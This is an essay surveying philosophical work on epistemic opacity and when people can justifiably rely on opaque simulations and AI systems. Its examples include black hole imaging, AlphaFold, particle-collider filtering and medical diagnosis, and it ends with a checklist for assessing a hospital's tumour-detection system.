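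Smith applied a stricter standard to aircraft. He argued that if investigators cannot rule out a factor as the cause of a crash, this can be reason enough to guard against it in future. The rule is attractive when p is unknown and the loss would be catastrophic, because it requires no estimate of p. It would be far too expensive to apply to a $50 product description.

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is the closest thing to an easily obtained record of how they got there. SusanC was testing a model that was supposed to filter out unsuitable stories, and it had passed some in which the characters were obviously attracted to each other. The written reasoning showed that the model had detected the attraction but passed the stories because the instructions mentioned only explicit sex. SusanC could tell from this how to fix the instructions without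 examining the model's weights.

SusanC warns that people cannot always understand such reasoning. The reasoning may also be incomplete, since Gurnee and colleagues found intermediate steps inside language models that did not appear in the output. But an inspection that misses most errors can be worthwhile if it is cheap enough. If reading the reasoning revealed only 20% of the errors in the $50,000 contracts, it would be worth up to $200 per contract, and it might take ten minutes.

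The Substack commenter was also surprised by Schliesser's use of "black box". In aviation, a black box is a device people install to find out what happened, while in AI the phrase usually means a system that nobody can monitor or audit. The commenter said that people have thought of computers as black boxes since the earliest days of computing, and asked what Humphreys adds.

The phrase "black box", as people use it of AI, leaves out the information needed to set a budget for inspection. The contracts and the product descriptions come from the same black box, but inspecting a contract is worth a thousand times as much as inspecting a product description. Humphreys' definition doesn't mention costs or benefits either, but it does require an agent and a time. Once we know who has to decide and by when, we can ask what that person would have to spend to learn more and what a mistake would cost,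 and Schliesser's version includes both questions explicitly.

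## Deciding whether to rely on a process nobody can follow

Even when a process is impractical or impossible to follow, someone has to decide whether to use its result. One influential argument for sometimes doing so is computational reliabilism, Durán and Formanek's view that people can justifiably believe the results of a reliable simulation even if they cannot check its steps.

Durán and Formanek were answering the sceptical argument that people are not justified in believing the results of most scientific computations, because justification requires checking every step and people cannot do that. Mathematicians faced a similar problem in the early twentieth century. Nobody can examine infinitely many numbers one by one, so mathematicians prove general statements about them by methods such as induction, and they had to ask what justifies those methods.

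### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek start from process reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck, but a reliable machine that made a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, and the customer does not have to know how it works.

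The version for simulations is:

If someone believes a claim at a given time as a result of a reliable computer simulation, they are justified in believing it at that time.

Here S is a person and p is a claim about the results, for example that they show the Arctic is warming. The definition does not require S to survey m, so it allows a belief to be justified without checking every step, contrary to the sceptic's assumption.

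Goldman's theory does not require the believer to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek find this unsatisfactory for science because it cannot explain why scientists take so much trouble to test their programs. They therefore also require a researcher who thinks a method is reliable to give reasons, and those reasons must come from methods that are reliable too. For example, Schelling's model of segregation needs a random starting arrangement. If the program that generates it is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however well the rest of the simulation works.

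Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reliable methods ends, so a determined sceptic could keep asking for further justification. But that request is now much easier to meet, because an engineer who could never check 100,000 updates may be able to check a few tests of the program that made them.

Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability. The first is verification and validation. Verification checks whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation checks whether the results fit the real world. In the simulation of the heated rod, no heat enters or leaves, so the 100 final temperatures should have the same total as the 100 starting ones. If a fault adds a degree anywhere during the run, the engineer can find it by comparing the two totals, though she would miss a fault that moved a degree from one point to another. To validate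 the program, she has to heat a real rod and measure its temperatures. If the rod loses heat to the air, the measurements will disagree with the results even if the program passes every verification test.

Robustness analysis, the second source, compares models with different structures to see whether they give the same result. Durán and Formanek cite Marco Ajelli and co-authors, who compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other represented regions connected by travel. The epidemics peaked at almost the same time, but 5–10% more of the population was infected in the regional model because it assumed that people within a region mix evenly. Durán and Formanek conclude that researchers can believe what the simulations agree on, such as the timing. This conclusion goes slightly too far, because both simulations used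 the same starting conditions, so their agreement could not reveal a mistake in those conditions.

A third source is the history of a technique's successes and failures, although a technique that works well in one field may fail in another. The fourth is the knowledge experts use to choose a simulation's assumptions and judge whether its results are plausible. Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak evidence by itself, since experts can be idiosyncratic, and regard verification and validation as stronger. But climate science has few data to validate against, so expert judgment has to count for more there. Durán and Formanek do not offer a way to measure how much reliability each source provides.

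### "Most of the time" in medicine

Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the view to medical AI in 2021. In a sentence that *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* quotes, they write that researchers are justified in believing an AI system's results because the algorithm "yields, most of the time, trustworthy results".

A doctor needs to know more than the system's overall accuracy. Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease, and that a system classifies 95% of ill patients and 95% of healthy patients correctly. Among 10,000 patients, it flags 95 of the 100 who are ill, but also 495 of the 9,900 who are healthy. Only 95 of the 590 flagged patients, or 16%, have the disease, while more than 99.9% of the unflagged patients are healthy. The doctor is therefore justified in believing that an unflagged patient is healthy, but should treat a flag only as a reason for another test.

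The 95% may also hold only where the developers measured it. A network can learn a "shortcut", as the network in the tank story did when it recognised the weather. If scans of cancer patients at one hospital usually come from a particular machine, a network might learn to recognise the machine instead of the cancer. More tests at the same hospital would not reveal this, because the shortcut works there.

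### Black holes, with and without machine learning

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder try to specify when scientists can rely on an opaque method. Their case is the Event Horizon Telescope, which combines radio telescopes around the world to get roughly the resolution of a single telescope as wide as the Earth. The telescopes capture only part of the signal, so many different images fit the data and algorithms have to fill the gaps. The work is slow. An image from data collected in 2021 appeared in 2025. A planned expansion would increase observing time from about a week a year to about three months, and machine learning might help scientists keep up.

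Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of biases that their choices may introduce.
3. Researchers test the method in an area that they have already explored by other means.
4. The method's results agree with those of independent methods.

If the first three hold, they think scientists can use an opaque method to monitor black holes that the telescope has already imaged. To go beyond what they have already explored, for example to a higher resolution, scientists also need the fourth.

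An example from cosmology shows why the first condition matters. Researchers trained a model on simulated universes, and it could estimate to within about 10% the density of matter in a whole universe from a single galaxy. But a model trained on one set of simulations failed on galaxies from another. Because the network was opaque, the researchers could not easily tell which of the patterns it had learned did not carry over.

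A search for asteroids in images from the Hubble Space Telescope went better. Volunteers identified 1,488 asteroid trails, which researchers used to train a classifier. The classifier then found 2,487 possible new trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701, or 68%. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the classifier's opacity did not undermine its reliability. However, anyone who accepted its output unchecked would have included 786 trails that the scientists did not confirm. The combination of the classifier and the people who checked its work is therefore what deserves trust here.

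Doboszewski and Elder are more worried about simulations of the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, which do not use machine learning. The Event Horizon Telescope team tested these simulations against 11 facts from observations. None of the standard models matched all 11. Six exploratory models seemed to, but each failed at least one test when the team ran it for longer. The team thought the models were probably missing some physics, but a measurement could also have been wrong, or a numerical problem could have distorted a prediction. Scientists therefore did not know whether the models were wrong or, if they were, what to change.

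Doboszewski and Elder acknowledge that failing a test does not in itself make a model opaque. A reliabilist would already hesitate to rely on these models because they do not fit the observations. Their opacity adds a different problem by making them hard for scientists to repair.

The simulations can also affect machine learning. PRIMO, an imaging method that learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes, produced an image of the black hole M87* that was twice as sharp as the original. The version that made the image does not use a deep neural network, so it is less opaque than methods that do. But it may inherit errors from the simulations, especially if scientists use it for Sagittarius A*. It also adds detail finer than the telescopes can resolve. No independent method can yet confirm this detail, and Doboszewski and Elder do not consider it reliable. They think two methods with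 deep networks would be easier to use as independent checks, so a more opaque method is not always riskier.

### AlphaFold and untested predictions

Users of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, must decide what to do with predictions that nobody has tested individually. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. By 2020, scientists had determined about 170,000 of these shapes, mostly through slow and expensive experiments. By 2024, AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million, and scientists still know of no general principle from which they could derive the shapes themselves.

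*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) presents three claims that cannot all be true in this case:

1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is also scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be "strongly opaque", meaning that no human knows it or has any way to access it.

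The paper accepts the first two and rejects the third. It defends the second by comparing AlphaFold with a lottery: I may know that only one ticket in a million wins without knowing that mine has lost. Likewise, scientists cannot know a particular structure from a high success rate alone. The paper infers that AlphaFold must have learned something like a principle of folding, and that science knows this principle even though no human does. It relies on the philosopher Alexander Bird's view that science as a whole can know things no individual scientist knows. On his view, the knowledge must be expressible as a claim, science must have ways to filter out falsehoods, and people or institutions must be able to use the knowledge in further work.

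We probably don't need to go this far. The paper assumes that AlphaFold has learned a principle of folding, but grants that it may use shortcuts that don't reflect how proteins fold in nature. It also considers a weaker version of the second claim, on which enough data and good error filtering could replace a known principle. It objects that this would show only that AlphaFold's outputs are reliable. Reliability may be enough for a biologist deciding whether to use a structure.

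The paper also argues that computational reliabilism does not work for AlphaFold, because standard validation is impossible for a structure that nobody has measured. But reliabilism does not require a separate test of every output. Biologists can test AlphaFold on proteins whose structures were not in its training data, much as developers test language models on new questions. The hard part is again deciding whether a new protein is similar enough to the ones tested.

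How certain a biologist needs to be about a predicted protein structure depends on how they will use it. In drug research, scientists often use AlphaFold's predictions to help choose molecules, then test the molecules in a laboratory without first confirming the protein's structure. If the structure is wrong, they will probably waste money on molecules that do not work. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues call the predictions "valuable hypotheses" that do not replace experiments. Scientists can reasonably use a hypothesis to choose the next experiment without claiming to know that it is true.

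### Finding out what went wrong

In 2004 Humphreys wrote that where people cannot remove opacity, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science" and improve models by trial and error. Creel agrees that a system's record of success matters, but thinks it is too early to give up on transparency.

One of her reasons is that scientists want explanations as well as predictions. On some leading accounts, explaining something means identifying its parts and how they affect each other, and one cannot do this from inputs and outputs alone. Another is that transparency helps people detect artefacts, which are results caused by a problem in the system. Scientists often have no other way to check a computation, so they need to examine how it produced the result.

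Creel's example is the Large Hadron Collider, where software discards all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. Physicists have considered using deep learning to choose which collisions to keep, and some have called the loss of transparency "a nightmare". The case is especially hard for reliabilism because the system discards the evidence of its own mistakes. Physicists could keep a random sample of the rejected collisions, but if one in ten million was important, a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 0.1% chance of including one.

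However, people can sometimes detect an artefact without looking inside. Cosmologists detected the coding errors in CLASS and CAMB by comparing the two packages' results, a method close to robustness analysis. They then had to examine the code to locate and correct the errors. So Creel's argument is strongest when someone has to repair a system or explain its results, and weaker when they only need to know whether to believe an output.

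### How much control scientists keep

The philosopher Emanuele Ratti argues in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* that Humphreys was too pessimistic about machine learning pushing people out of the centre of science. Ratti adapts an idea from the debate about who is responsible for autonomous weapons. In his account, scientists have epistemic control over a system to the extent that it responds to their field's standards ("tracking") and they can understand, in the field's own terms, how it works ("tracing").

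Ratti first argues that opacity reduces control only for some purposes. In cancer research, a biologist who wants to explain how a tumour develops needs to know how genes and proteins interact, and a model with a huge number of variables may not reveal this. But a biologist who wants to sort tumours into types can compare the model's classification with clinical and laboratory measurements. The same model can therefore be under scientists' control for classification but not for explanation.

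The second argument is that people make many of the decisions that shape a system, even if they do not choose its weights. They select the data and decide how to measure success. In the medical example above, the system flags 95% of ill patients (its recall), but only 16% of the patients it flags are ill (its precision). Developers can usually increase precision by flagging fewer patients, but the system will then miss more ill patients. Somebody has to decide whether it is worse to miss ill patients or to flag healthy ones, and can do so without understanding the network.

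Developers can choose the measure of success and still not know whether the network has learned a shortcut. Ratti accepts that control is only partial, and adds that the tools also influence the scientists. If opaque models are good at classification but poor at explanation, biologists who use them may start to prefer questions they can answer by classification. An assessor who asks only whether the system is reliable could miss this change.

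### Trusting people and relying on machines

Scientists depend on work they cannot check, because no member of a large team has the expertise to check everyone else's. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that this requires trust, which differs from reliance because it can be betrayed, as when a colleague fakes data. When we merely rely on something, such as a thermometer, its failure can only disappoint us. A scientist who does not understand an instrument can trust its designers, because they understand it and can take responsibility for it. If an AI system is essentially opaque, nobody understands it well enough to take that responsibility.

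Koskinen objects that Durán and Formanek do not distinguish trust from reliance. They describe well how scientists test opaque systems, but they do not say who can answer for a system's internal workings. She also considers treating a scientist and an AI system as one extended agent, but the scientist would then have to answer for a process that neither the scientist nor the developers fully understand.

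The objection seems too demanding if it requires someone to understand every mechanism. Doctors can prescribe a drug without a complete account of how it works if they trust the people who ran the trials. Those people can take responsibility for the trials' design and the honesty of the report. AI developers and testers could do the same for their tests, but they could not vouch for everything a network does. Koskinen points out that scientific instruments can have value judgments built into them, and a network might trade one kind of error for another in ways that no one chose or knows about.

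Some philosophers reply that we do not expect people to be transparent either. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, compares opaque AI with human experts. A person in the path of a hurricane may have to decide whether to leave home based on a forecast whose reasoning only meteorologists can follow. A patient would need something like a medical education to follow a doctor's reasoning fully. Relying on such experts is reasonable and often necessary. Ross suggests that people demand transparency from AI mainly as a sign that it is trustworthy, and that there may be other ways to establish its trustworthiness.

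The comparison with a doctor works best from the layperson's point of view. Other experts can often examine a doctor's reasons even if the patient cannot, so in Humphreys' terms the reasoning may be opaque to the patient but at least partly transparent to a colleague. With a large neural network, even the developers cannot follow all the relevant steps.

One objection is that doctors cannot fully observe their own thinking either. A radiologist may notice that a shadow looks wrong before being able to say why. Koskinen answers that a scientific claim needs a public justification, which can be independent of how someone first thought of it. This is a good answer, but it does not always separate people from machines. If a network flags a possible tumour, a biopsy can independently justify the finding, just as it can for the radiologist's suspicion. If the network predicts that a patient will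 become ill in ten years, such a test may not be available in time. The important question in both cases is whether anyone can justify the output without relying on the opaque process.

People and machines also make different mistakes. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers identify a scene as a toaster, whatever else was in it. Scientists have had a long time to learn how people go wrong and to develop precautions, but many of these may not work for AI. Unlike a human expert, who can explain a decision, lose a licence or go to court, a network cannot take responsibility for its decisions.

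A hospital can test an AI system on 10,000 old scans and repeat the test after every update, which would be impractical with a radiologist. The hospital may therefore have better evidence about the system's error rate than about the radiologist's. The comparison with experts thus supports relying on some opaque systems, as long as someone checks them the way people check experts.

### Why the choice of concept matters

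Whether evidence of reliability is enough depends on what someone means by calling a system opaque or a black box.

| The complaint | Does good evidence of reliability resolve it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows all the relevant steps | Often, if people only need to believe the output, although the process is still opaque |
| Nobody knows why the system succeeds or fails | Only as long as it is used in conditions like those of the tests |
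| Nobody can work out what would happen in other cases | No, because a correct answer may come without understanding |
| The owner keeps the workings secret | No, and outsiders may not be able to check the evidence either |
| The person affected cannot get reasons for a decision | No |

An assessor who used only Humphreys' definition of opacity would miss an important difference between simulations of the black holes M87* and Sagittarius A*. Both are opaque by that definition, because no one can follow all their steps. But Doboszewski and Elder also use Winsberg's idea of opacity, which concerns whether scientists know why a model succeeds or fails. In that sense the simulations of Sagittarius A* are much more worrying, because scientists can identify a clear group of models that fit M87* but not one that fits Sagittarius A*.

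The last two complaints are about what people are entitled to know. If independent tests had shown that COMPAS predicted reoffending very accurately, the judge would have had better reason to believe its scores, but Eric Loomis still could not have found out whether a wrong entry on his form had raised his score. The overall accuracy rate would have reflected such errors without showing which cases they affected. It also would not have given him reasons for the decision. Creel notes that European data protection law, which has applied since May 2018, gives people affected by some automated decisions a right to an explanation.

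Doboszewski and Elder accept this limit. They point out that bias in an image of a black hole is unlikely to seriously harm anyone, whereas there are good reasons to prefer interpretable models in court. Conversely, a company could end the secrecy around its scores by publishing a simple formula for them, but the formula might still predict nothing.

### Questions for an assessor

Suppose a hospital is considering a system that looks for tumours in scans. Whoever assesses the system could ask the following questions in order, because an early answer may make some later ones unnecessary.

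1. What will people use the output for, who is responsible for the decision, and when do they have to make it? Choosing which scans a radiologist reads first is a different use from deciding who needs no further care.

2. What does the responsible person not know, and why? If the supplier is keeping something secret, the hospital can ask for it. If the staff lack training, they can consult an expert. If nobody can follow the system, the hospital needs other evidence.

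3. Does anyone need an explanation or have a right to reasons? If so, and the system cannot provide them, the hospital should look for another system or make sure that a person can justify the decision independently.

4. Can someone check each output without following the process? If a second test is quick and accurate, the system's opacity matters much less. The assessor should also ask about cases that the system does not flag, since nobody may look at those again.

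5. How often is the system wrong, and in which ways? The evidence should concern the version that the hospital will use and patients like its own. It should give separate error rates for ill and healthy patients, and the assessor should work out what these mean if the disease is rare.

6. How independent is the evidence? Two tests that use data from the same scanner may share a flaw. If the supplier ran all the tests, someone else should repeat at least some of them.

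7. What will happen when the system fails or conditions change? The hospital needs to know who would notice, whether anyone could find the cause, who would answer for the harm, and whether doctors could manage without the system.

8. Would it be worth paying for more surveillance, and if not, is the output valuable enough to accept the remaining risk? The hospital might then use the system freely, use it only with certain checks, or decide not to use it.
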